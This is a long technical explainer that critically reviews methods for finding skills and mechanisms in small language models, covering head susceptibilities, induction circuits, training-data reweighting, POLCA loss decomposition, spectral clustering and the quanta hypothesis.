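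Near a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of the loss on A has almost no effect on A's susceptibilities. A small perturbation and its opposite raise the average loss by the same amount, but their first-order effects on the loss on A have opposite signs and cancel. The susceptibilities therefore depend mainly on the curvature of the loss on A, so two examples can have similar susceptibilities even if their gradients point in opposite directions.

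### From heads to a matrix of examples

The susceptibilities form a table $X$ with one row for each of $n$ examples and one column for each of $H$ heads. Baker and colleagues standardise every column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the table by its transpose gives an $n \times n$ matrix with the entries

$$(XX^\top)_{AB} = \sum_{C} X_{AC}\, X_{BC}.$$

An entry is large and positive when the heads with high susceptibilities to one example also have high susceptibilities to the other, and likewise for low ones. The matrix has the same form as $GG^\top$, with heads in place of weights.

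Work on susceptibilities usually reports the principal components of $X$, which contain the same information as the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$. If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of $XX^\top$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the examples' scores on the corresponding principal component are $\sqrt{\lambda}\,u$. The vector $X^\top u$, scaled to length 1, contains each head's *loading* on that component. The component's share of the variance is $\lambda$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

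The rank of $XX^\top$ can't exceed $H$, so a model with 16 heads gives at most 16 nonzero eigenvalues, even for 260,000 examples. The loss kernel of the same model could have thousands. The examples can still form more than 16 groups, because a space with few dimensions can hold many separate clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) reports 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. But if two mechanisms affect all the heads in the same proportions, no analysis of $X$ can tell them apart.

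### The first component

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so it often assembles words from fragments, such as "wa", "vel" and "ength". They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, legal opinions, emails and scientific papers, and analysed the two layers separately.

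| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component has nearly the same loading on every head. Its scores are mostly positive for the ends of words, closing brackets and induction examples, and mostly negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation, which a model with this vocabulary has to learn. Despite its nearly uniform loadings, it isn't a common mode, because its scores vary across examples.

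Part of this uniformity may come from the way they estimate susceptibilities. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. In their estimate, the average relative loss on A in the second part comes from a run that perturbs all the weights, not just those of the head. If $\Delta_A = \ell_A - L$ and $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss from perturbing $C$, one can rewrite their estimate as

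$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}_C[\phi_C, \Delta_A] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_C[\phi_C]\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\Delta_A] - \mathbb{E}_C[\Delta_A]\big).$$

The subscripts show which weights are perturbed. Perturbing the whole network usually changes losses much more than perturbing one head, so the bracket on the right is almost the same for every head. Standardising the columns removes the factor in front of the bracket, so this term alone would produce a large component with equal loadings on all heads.

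The extra term can also reverse the sign of the susceptibility. In the example with three perturbations, the relative loss on A rose by 0.3 on average. If it rises by 0.8 when all the weights move, the extra term is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the susceptibility becomes +0.03 instead of −0.02. The head would then appear to suppress a token it helps to predict. The formula doesn't show how large this effect is in practice, but the possible reversal is a reason not to conclude from the first component that every head suppresses the ends of words.

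### The second component and induction

On the second component, the ends of words have positive scores and induction examples have negative ones. An example counts as induction if its last two tokens appeared together earlier in the text and the second follows the first at most 5% of the time in general. The definition also excludes very common tokens such as "the".

Earlier work on the same model had found two induction heads in the second layer and, in the first layer, two heads that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the current token. Baker and colleagues count all five as the induction circuit. In each layer, the second component had positive loadings on the circuit's heads and negative loadings on all the others. Random signs would split a layer's eight heads correctly with a chance of about 1 in 127, since the loadings can't all have the same sign.

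Induction examples have negative scores, so the circuit's heads have relatively low susceptibilities to them and the other heads have relatively high ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction while the rest of the model suppresses it. This interpretation makes sense only as a comparison between heads. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that the raw susceptibilities to induction examples are positive for all the heads, including the induction heads. Taken literally, positive values would mean that even the induction heads suppress induction.

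Several checks supported the result. The circuit's heads again had positive loadings in three more models trained from different random seeds, where different heads form the circuit. Ten fresh samples of tokens gave nearly the same components. Baker and colleagues also analyzed whole datasets at many points in training, which again separated the induction heads from the other heads in the second layer. However, this analysis put the two groups into different components and didn't recover the five-head circuit as a unit.

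Susceptibilities also depend on more than the correct next token. In text from scientific papers, one attention head's susceptibilities for the token "to" formed two distinct peaks, positive when "to" was an ordinary English word and negative when it was part of a typesetting command for an arrow. Another head's susceptibilities separated slashes in web addresses from slashes between alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

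Two other checks gave less support to the idea of expression and suppression. Removing a head's output should raise the loss on tokens that the head helps to predict. For the two heads and two datasets that Baker and colleagues plotted, the correlation between this change in loss and the susceptibilities was negligible. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information, which may be true, but the result doesn't show what that information is about. They also found no consistent link between the susceptibilities and how strongly a head's output weights directly raise a token's score. Both comparisons used raw susceptibilities, in which the first component may mask everything else. Repeating them with the second component alone would be a fairer test.

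The third component had high scores for some of the heads that earlier experiments had linked to closing brackets, but the match was much weaker. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components to be enough on their own in larger models.

### How the second component grows during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training, this time combining all 16 heads in one table of 260,000 examples. The first component accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training, when the second accounted for 2.62%.

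The induction heads formed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among induction examples rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. On a UMAP plot of all the examples, the long, thin cloud of points became thicker, with induction examples on one side and the ends of words on the other. These two groups were not separated at step 9,000.

The timing supports the link with the circuit, though many other things also change in 8,500 steps of training. The heads also separate less cleanly in the combined table. There, the second component's loadings are broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second, and the circuit's heads stand out only compared with others in their own layer. So this version of the component partly describes a difference between layers.

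In the same plots, spaces that follow a long run of other spaces, as in indented code, formed a separate fin on the side of the cloud. Wang and colleagues found the fin in all four models. It was not visible on a plot of the first three principal components, so the information that separates it is probably in the fourth component or later, each of which accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance. They suggest that the network counts consecutive spaces, but they don't yet know how it does this or whether a few heads are responsible.

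### Retraining without induction examples

Wang and Murfet used the second component to change what a model learns. Their theory starts from the fact that a susceptibility is, up to a constant, the rate at which $\mathbb{E}[\phi_C]$ changes as an example's weight in the training data increases. For small changes in the examples' weights, the effect on all the heads is therefore the table of susceptibilities multiplied by the list of those changes. The smallest reweighting that moves the heads along one component's loadings changes each example's weight in proportion to its score on that component.

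The experiment used a simplified version of this rule:

1. Compute the susceptibilities of the original trained model to all the tokens in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text.
2. Calculate each token's score on the second component.
3. Multiply the loss on tokens with scores below −2 by a chosen factor: 0, 1, 2 or 4. Leave tokens with scores above 0 unchanged, and interpolate in between.
4. Train new models from scratch on the reweighted text for up to about 20,000 steps, with four random seeds for each factor.

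Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a factor of 0. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the token they should copy. The unweighted models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a factor of 4 often had three.

Wang and Murfet then computed susceptibilities for the original model and for one new model with each factor. The last column below gives the second component's share of the variance remaining after the first.

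| Model | First component | Second component | Second, as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.75% | 2.24% | 53% |
| Factor 1 (unweighted) | 94.13% | 2.96% | 50% |
| Factor 0 (induction removed) | 97.07% | 0.98% | 33% |
| Factor 2 | 94.48% | 2.88% | 52% |
| Factor 4 | 95.84% | 2.16% | 52% |

Without induction examples, the second component shrinks to a third of its size in the unweighted model. This drop is well beyond the variation expected from the measurement. The original model's second component was 2.62% in the earlier study and 2.24% here, where the sampler took smaller steps and more draws. But the component doesn't measure the strength of the circuit, because the model with a factor of 4 has stronger induction heads than the unweighted one and a smaller second component.

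Removing induction examples also had the side effect of changing the susceptibilities to numbers, left brackets and parts of words, and it gave the highest test loss of the four settings. Computing the scores took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

In two simpler experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand. Replacing every run of spaces with a single space broke up the fin of space tokens. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a new fin, with the brackets arranged by how many others came before them. These experiments support the idea that patterns in the data produce the shapes on the map, but Wang and Murfet didn't use eigenvectors to choose the edits.

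### Choosing between two algorithms

Another experiment used susceptibilities to choose between mechanisms that give the same answers on the training data. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which method it learned.

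Wang and Murfet computed whole-network susceptibilities for models of both kinds and looked for training examples with a large difference between them. These included strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the theory predicted that adding more of them to the training data would favour counting. In 100 models trained on the original data, the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310. The average fell to 0.004 when the training data contained many more of the nearly nested strings, so all 100 models had learned to count.

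A second set of strings, with nearly equal numbers of brackets, was meant to favour nesting, and it raised the average to 0.497. The strings were predicted to do this by increasing the local learning coefficient of the counting solution, which would have made that solution less favoured. Instead, they lowered the coefficient for both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order theory.

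This is stronger evidence than the induction experiment in one respect. Both algorithms give the same answer on every training example, so the experimenters couldn't have used the labels alone to choose which examples to add. But they had to start with trained models of both kinds, so they didn't discover the two algorithms with this method.

### How far the evidence goes

Before the retraining experiments, the evidence for the second component was a correlation between induction examples, a known set of heads, and the period when those heads formed. Retraining adds a causal link by showing that the model needs the examples the component picks out in order to develop induction heads.

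That link isn't very surprising, because training that never rewards continuing repeated sequences does little to teach a model to continue them. A simple search for repeated pairs of tokens would also have found most of those sequences. All of the altered training sets used the component's scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the eigenvector was a better guide than such a search. A natural comparison would be to remove the same number of tokens chosen by the search, and the same number chosen at random. The experiment also tested only one side of the component, because the ends of words kept their normal weight.

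Retraining also doesn't directly test whether examples share a mechanism in the finished network, because two kinds of example could both be necessary for a circuit to form even if only one of them uses it afterwards. To test the finished network, one could disable the heads in proportion to their loadings and check whether the losses on examples rise in line with their scores. The earlier experiments that removed heads one at a time come close to this for the induction heads, but ablation effects did not correlate with raw susceptibilities, so the general case is uncertain.

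A component with 2% or 3% of the variance can still matter. The first component is so large because all the heads respond alike, and at least part of that may be an artefact. The second component accounts for about half of the remaining variance. In Wang and colleagues' table, the second to sixth components have shares of 2.62%, 0.58%, 0.33%, 0.28% and 0.22%. The gap after the second is wide enough for its direction to be stable, as the repeated samples confirmed, but a little noise could mix the later ones.

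The component can't define a group of examples, because it contrasts induction with the ends of words, and nothing suggests that the ends of words share a mechanism. Even among induction examples, it accounts for only 6.4% of the variance. It does rank examples well by how much they involve the induction heads compared with the other heads, but this was in a two-layer model where someone already knew what to look for.

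### Following the losses through training

Susceptibilities and the loss kernel both depend on artificial perturbations around a trained network. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) instead uses the weight changes that occurred during training. Its method, POLCA, splits each example's change in loss into contributions from different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose losses fell at similar times along the same direction.

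The split matters because contributions can cancel. Suppose a training step changes two weights by −0.2 and −0.1, and an example has the gradient (1, −2). To first order, the change in the first weight lowers the example's loss by 0.2 and the change in the second raises it by 0.2, so the total loss stays the same even though the step affected the example along both directions.

The algorithm has five steps:

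1. Choose the directions. At regular points during training, find the direction of greatest curvature in the average loss, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.
2. For each direction $b$, example A and interval between saved checkpoints, calculate the contribution
$$(b \cdot g_A)\,\big(b \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)\big),$$
plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of A's loss along $b$, and the second is how far training moved along it.
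3. Add up the contributions over time. This gives each example one curve per direction, its *projected loss*.
4. Discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over training, since these mostly reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, discard the examples whose own projected loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction, using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned.

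The method can assign an example to a different cluster for each direction, which suits polygenic examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues present it partly as a way to handle these examples, which were difficult for Michaud and colleagues.

A loss kernel uses random perturbations to detect any shared sensitivity near the final weights, including along directions in which training never moved. POLCA measures changes over training steps, so it can't measure sensitivity along those directions, but it can use timing to distinguish skills. If the network learned two skills thousands of steps apart, their curves will differ even if the skills depend on overlapping weights at the end. POLCA needs a dense series of checkpoints, and its results describe how the network learned its answers, which may differ from how it finally computes them. Examples can also improve together by coincidence, or because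 two mechanisms developed at the same time.

### Carrying the one

The first test used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer is a separate example, and the obvious skills are getting the digit right in each of the four positions. Carrying is a less obvious skill. In 907 + 526, the 7 and the 6 make 13, so the tens digit has to include an extra 1. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions.

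Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. The table shows the highest proportion of carries in any one cluster and the percentage of clusters with a late breakthrough. A breakthrough is late if the cluster's curve accelerates most after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest proportion of carries | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
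|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

The best POLCA cluster contained about 74% of the carries, not counting examples that the clustering algorithm treated as outliers. Splitting the loss by direction therefore shows a pattern that isn't visible in the total loss.

For finding carries, however, the choice of directions seems to matter less than having several of them, since random directions reach 0.902. POLCA also had an advantage in this comparison, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose both the clustering settings and the type of directions for their performance on the arithmetic task. Each score in the middle column is the best of many clusters, and the experimenters needed to know about carrying to pick that cluster. High-curvature directions matter much more for finding late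 breakthroughs.

### Grammar in Wikipedia

The second test used a language model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter for oscillation, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One direction had a cluster for "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence, another for commas after a parenthetical phrase, and a third for repeated line breaks. Clustering the ordinary loss curves produced only two groups, padding tokens and the continuations of nouns.

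For some clusters, the projected losses moved oppositely. Along one direction, the loss fell for nouns that rename the noun before them while it rose for nouns in similar positions that don't, such as items in a list. At other times the pattern reversed. A negative term in a gradient similarity appears as this kind of opposition during training. The two groups look alike on the surface, so a shared context or output is less likely to explain the difference.

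The figure of 22 out of 26 is harder to interpret. A cluster received a simple label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of its tokens at the predicted position or at any one of the three before it. Nouns and punctuation are common enough in Wikipedia that some arbitrary groups of tokens might meet this threshold, and the clustering had several chances to produce a suitable group for each direction. Applying the same labelling rule to random groups of the same sizes would show how many to expect by chance. Kangaslahti and colleagues also warn that a high-curvature direction may combine several concepts, and that non-perpendicular directions might separate them better.

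## Spectral clustering and the number of groups

An eigenvector gives every example a graded score, and it often takes several eigenvectors to describe one group of examples. *Spectral clustering* is the standard method for combining eigenvectors to divide the examples into separate groups. Its main difficulty is choosing the number of groups.

### From similarities to groups

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* describes three closely related versions of the algorithm. One of them sorts $n$ examples into $k$ groups as follows:

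1. Give every pair of examples an *affinity* $W_{ij}$, a similarity that is never negative.
2. Add up each example's affinities to get its *degree* $d_i$, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
3. Compute the *normalised graph Laplacian*, $L = I - D^{-1/2}\, W D^{-1/2}$.
4. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. (Because of the minus sign, these are the leading eigenvectors of the rescaled affinity matrix.)
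5. Write these eigenvectors side by side as columns. Each row now holds $k$ numbers, which are the coordinates of one example. Scale every row to length 1.
6. Group the resulting points with *k-means*. This algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

The Laplacian is useful because, for any vector $v$,

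$$v^\top L v = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\left(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2.$$

An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue must keep this sum small, so it gives nearly equal values to examples with high affinity, apart from the scaling by degree. If the examples form $k$ connected groups with no affinity between groups, $L$ has exactly $k$ eigenvalues of zero, one per group, regardless of the groups' size or tightness. This is an advantage over the raw similarity matrix, where a loose group of 1,000 examples can have a larger eigenvalue than a tight group of 20.

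If we leave out each example's similarity to itself, the Laplacian for the three lists and two brackets from earlier has eigenvalues 0, 0.44, 1.44, 1.44 and 1.67. With $k = 2$, all three lists map to the point (0.87, 0.50) and both brackets to (0.50, −0.87), so k-means will almost certainly separate the two groups.

### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud and colleagues were the first to map a language model's skills this way. They call the skills *quanta* and conjecture that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), applies spectral clustering to the cosine similarities between per-example gradients. Because QDG takes a lot of compute, they used it on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million non-embedding parameters. They clustered 10,000 examples from the test set of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

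Michaud and colleagues kept only examples with a loss below 0.1, partly because a model that gets an example wrong may have no mechanism for it. They also guessed that examples with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic. Clustering assumes that every example is monogenic, which they call "likely unrealistic". To remove induction, they dropped any example whose right answer completed a three-token sequence that had already occurred in the context, but they admit that this filter misses some cases.

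They asked for 400 clusters, an average of 25 examples each. Many of the clusters, though not all, seemed coherent to them on inspection. They did not report how many of the 400 seemed coherent, but the clusters they published include the numbered sequences mentioned earlier.

They repeated the procedure on a model with 33 million weights trained on TinyStories, again with 10,000 examples and 400 clusters. This time they used a looser filter, keeping tokens with a loss below 1 bit, so the model gave each correct token a probability of more than 50%. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained commas after phrases about time, such as "A few moments later" and "All of a sudden", and a third contained the quotation marks that open a character's speech.

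One cluster contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, such as "door" after "So he moved the". The nouns differ from story to story, so a shared output can't explain the cluster. The examples seem to be grouped together because they all require the model to find the right noun earlier in the text.

### Perpendicular gradients with a similarity of one half

Cosines can be negative and affinities can't, so Michaud and colleagues convert each cosine $C_{ij}$ into an *angular similarity*,

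$$\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(C_{ij})}{\pi}.$$

The arccosine is the angle between the two gradients in radians. The formula gives 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for opposite ones. The angle between perpendicular gradients is $\pi/2$, so their similarity is 0.5.

| Cosine | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angular similarity** | 1 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0 |

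Perpendicular gradients are supposed to indicate that two examples have nothing in common, but in a collection of 10,000, every example now has a moderately strong connection to thousands of unrelated ones.

In a group of 20 examples with cosines of 0.9 to each other and 0 to everything else, each member has a total affinity of about 16 to the rest of its group (19 × 0.86) and 4,990 to the examples outside it (9,980 × 0.5). So 99.7% of each member's affinity is to examples with which it has a cosine of 0.

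The Laplacian's eigenvalues then depend on group size. With plain cosines as affinities, this tight group would have an eigenvalue of 0, and so would a separate loose group of 1,000 examples with cosines of 0.1. With angular similarities, and all other pairs perpendicular, the loose group has an eigenvalue of about 0.994, the tight group has one of about 0.999, and a direction with no structure has one of 1.0001. The loose group therefore comes first, as it does in the raw matrix.

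The tight group is still present, since 0.999 is below 1, and 400 eigenvectors leave room for many groups. But if the large groups have internal structure, each can take up several eigenvectors that come before those of the small groups. The small groups are then likely to merge with each other or with a large one.

Setting negative cosines to zero and leaving the rest unchanged would remove the baseline of 0.5, but that wouldn't be quite enough. Each member of the tight group has a total similarity of 17 to its own group, while an average leftover similarity of 0.002 to the 9,980 outsiders would add up to about 20.

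A better solution is to connect each example only to its nearest neighbours and give every other pair an affinity of zero. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* recommends connecting all pairs only if the similarity function itself picks out local neighbourhoods, which angular similarity doesn't do.

### The eigengap rule

The usual way to choose $k$ is the *eigengap rule*, which puts the eigenvalues of the Laplacian in increasing order and picks the $k$ just before the largest jump. If $k$ groups have no affinity between them, the first $k$ eigenvalues are zero and the next is positive. If the groups have a little affinity, the zeros become small positive numbers, but there should still be a jump after the $k$th. For the lists and brackets, the largest jump is from 0.44 to 1.44, which correctly gives two groups.

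The rule works when there are a few clearly separate groups, but it fails when groups vary widely in size and the eigenvalues depend on size, as they do with angular similarities.

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 skills, each example uses one of them, and the frequency of the skill with rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-1.083}$. (Michaud and colleagues predict this exponent for language models.) A sample of 10,000 examples would contain about 1,700 examples of the most common skill, 140 of the tenth, 12 of the hundredth and 1 of the thousandth. The frequencies of the hundredth and the next skill differ by only about 1%. The eigenvalues decrease just as smoothly, with large jumps only among the first few, so the rule would choose a handful of groups instead of 1,000.

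Differences in how tight the groups are also blur their order, and noise can change eigenvalues by more than the gap between neighbours. A spectrum with a long tail like this can lack a gap even when there are discrete groups, so the eigenvalues can't be used to count them.

### Skill frequencies

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose $k$. This mattered because they wanted to use the cluster sizes to test their theory of why larger models do better.

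The theory is short. Suppose that the skill with rank $r$ is needed on a share of examples proportional to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that a model learns the most common skills first. A model with $n$ skills then still fails on the examples that need a rarer one, and their share is

$$\sum_{r>n} r^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha},$$

approximately. If the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, the part of the loss that scale can remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ on six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh that didn't fit the trend. The theory therefore predicts that the frequencies of skills fall off with an exponent of −1.083.

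To test this, they sorted the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Each choice of $k$ gave a different curve, and some weren't very straight, so they drew the curves for many values of $k$ and measured the slope of the envelope, the outer edge that the curves form together. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the result very roughly compatible with the prediction of −1.08.

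The difference in slope matters because $\alpha$ is the slope's magnitude minus 1. A slope of −1.24 therefore gives $\alpha = 0.24$, about three times the measured value of 0.083. Halving the removable loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters at $\alpha = 0.083$, compared with 18 times as many at $\alpha = 0.24$. An uncertainty of 0.2 around −1.24 allows any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44, so a wide range of theories would have passed the same test.

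Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on the parity network described earlier, where they had set the frequencies of the 500 subtasks themselves. The envelope had a slope of about −1.1, but the true exponent was −1.4, even though the groups were known exactly and the network solved the examples almost perfectly. The measured slope was too flat, whereas the slope for the language model was steeper than predicted. If the language model result had the same bias, correcting for it would move the result further from the prediction. An error of this size also means that even a perfect match in the language model would have been weak evidence for the prediction.

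The error of 0.2 in the exponent comes from a simulation in which the researchers gave each of 1,000 subtasks its own random direction and added noise to make individual gradients. They adjusted the number of dimensions and the noise until the curves resembled those of the language model. In the best match, the noise was twice as long as the signal, which implies a cosine of only about 0.2 between two gradients from the same subtask. The slope of the envelope still followed the true exponent, with errors of about 0.2. The parity experiment had larger errors, so an error of 0.2 is probably too optimistic for a real network.

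The sample is also a problem, and better clustering wouldn't fix it. The theory is about how often each skill is needed in the training data, but the clusters come from a sample that leaves out induction examples, which are very common, and all examples that are even moderately hard for the model. The skill frequencies in this sample could have a different slope from those in the full data.

So the cluster sizes neither confirm nor refute the predicted distribution of skills. The clusters may still be meaningful, because a method can sort many examples correctly but get the distribution of group sizes wrong. For the parity network, Michaud and colleagues report only the slope, not how many examples were grouped with others from the same subtask.

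### Clusters without a preset number

Gordon and colleagues avoid choosing $k$ by looking for one cluster at a time. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and described each token by its susceptibilities, which are the responses of 32 components of Pythia-14M. They standardised each component's values and then subtracted each token's average over the components. Without the subtraction, the components' tendency to respond alike would dominate the distances between tokens.

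Next, Gordon and colleagues connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger connections between closer ones. They scaled the distances by the distance to each token's 45th neighbour, so that a sparse region could be as well connected as a dense one. Most unrelated pairs have no connection in such a graph, which avoids the problem of the 0.5 baseline.

Their measure of a good cluster is *conductance*. For a set of examples $S$,

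$$\text{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{total weight of connections leaving } S}{\text{total degree of } S},$$

or the total degree of everything outside $S$, if that is smaller. It is 0 for a set with no outside connections and 1 for a set with no inside ones. In the five-example matrix, the two brackets have a total degree of 1.8, of which 0.6 goes to the lists, so their conductance is 0.33. A set of one list and one bracket has a conductance of 0.93.

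The search for clusters has these steps:

1. Pick a random token that the search hasn't dealt with yet.
2. Imagine a random walk along the connections that jumps back to this token with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the tokens by how much time the walk spends on them. (A fast approximation gives a nonzero score to roughly 10,000 tokens.)
3. Go down the ranking and find the cut-off at which the tokens above it have the lowest conductance.
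4. If this set contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the starting point was inside the large, dense main body of the data, where there is no natural boundary. Set all the ranked tokens aside.
5. If the set has fewer than 20 tokens, set only the starting token aside.
6. Otherwise, record the set as a cluster and set its members aside.
7. Repeat until no more than 0.1% of the tokens, or 780, are left.

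This gave 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, and together they cover about 64% of the data. The method can leave examples unassigned, which is an advantage over k-means, since k-means must put even the most unusual examples in a cluster.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis, and the dollar sign that opens a formula is in a different cluster from the one that closes it. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. They examined 30 random clusters, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

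Shared outputs alone do not easily explain these results. Shared context is a more serious alternative explanation, because the text around an asterisk in an algebra exercise is very different from the text around one in a web page. One of the 13 sources consists of computer-generated maths problems in a few fixed formats, and it accounts for many of the clusters.

### Sparse autoencoders and larger models

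To check their clusters, Gordon and colleagues compared them with the features of sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones trained on three layers of Pythia-70M.

A feature counted as a match if, in at least 80% of the cluster's examples, it was unusually active on the target token compared with other tokens in the same passage. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most matched features were active less than 5% of the time on tokens from other clusters chosen at random.

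That baseline is too easy to beat, though. A feature that responds to every opening bracket would match every cluster of opening brackets and still be inactive on most other clusters, which contain other tokens. Showing that both methods make the same distinctions would require checking that the feature for brackets in function calls is inactive on brackets in multiple-choice questions. The missing matches are also hard to interpret, because the features come from a different model and several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster. Gordon and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the match rate.

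They also tested whether the clusters hold together in larger models by recomputing the susceptibilities of the same tokens in five models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, building a new graph for each, and measuring the conductance of the original clusters. It was well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. The clusters therefore aren't specific to one small model. But random sets are again an easy comparison, since tokens that are all commas would probably stay close together in any model. Random sets of commas would be a better control for a cluster of commas.

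Searching for new clusters in the larger models gave surprising numbers:

| Parameters in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

A model with 100 times as many parameters presumably has more mechanisms, not half as many. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances are noisier with more components, and that larger models respond to more patterns, which may blur the clusters together. Whatever the reason, the count clearly depends on how well the method detects mechanisms as well as on how many the model has.

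Changing how the weights are perturbed has a similar effect. Replacing the usual sampling with plain Gaussian noise, which ignores the training loss, reduced the number of clusters from 510 to 288 in the same search on the same tokens and model. The clusters were smaller, at 567 tokens on average, and contained less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. This is good evidence that accounting for the training loss brings out finer distinctions, but it also means that the number of clusters depends on how the weights are perturbed as well as on Pythia-14M.

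### Tests against known groups

The most impressive score for gradient clustering comes from Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. They took solutions to maths problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and computed the gradient of a third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each complete solution. They then randomly projected the gradients and clustered them. The clusters matched the model that produced each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of a cluster's members that belong there with the share of the right members that the cluster includes.

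*Gradient Atoms* overstates the result by citing this figure as confirmation that gradient clustering reliably recovers functional groupings. The two models differ in wording and layout, and Kim and colleagues found that the format of an answer strongly affects its gradient. A program that only counted words might separate the two models' text too. The test also had only two groups, and the user chooses the number of clusters, so it gives no evidence that the method can discover how many groups there are.

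The clusters were still useful in practice. Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate either author on request, then split the models' attempts at each problem evenly between the two styles. This solved more problems than ordinary training, and training with cluster labels worked almost as well as training with the authors' real names. On a general collection of maths solutions with no known groups, training by cluster improved results by up to 10%. Some of that gain might come from splitting the data at all, rather than from these particular clusters, since even a random split sometimes helped in a separate number puzzle.

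That puzzle would be a better test of whether gradient clusters match mechanisms, because its solutions come from two search algorithms, one that follows each path to its end before trying another and one that explores many paths in parallel. Wu and colleagues knew which algorithm had produced each solution, but used the gradient clusters only on the maths data.

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) got more modest results on a harder test, recovering the known skills in a synthetic reasoning task. Clustering examples by the trained model's embedding of the last token was 38.4% accurate, while clustering them by how their losses changed during training was 61.0% accurate. The losses were measured at 120 checkpoints in each of ten training runs with different random mixtures of skills. Clustering by loss changes is closer to loss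 covariance than to gradient similarity, and the result supports the idea that examples whose losses move together tend to need the same skill. But this method still put roughly four in ten examples in the wrong group, even though the skills were cleanly defined.

No comparable test exists for natural text, where nobody knows the right groups, so critics have focused on whether people can make sense of the clusters. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that the quanta found by methods like QDG often don't correspond to interpretable skills. They cite only Michaud and colleagues, who had said that many but not all clusters were coherent, so their claim is a more pessimistic reading of the same evidence. Still, the published clusters are a selection, and nobody has scored all 400.

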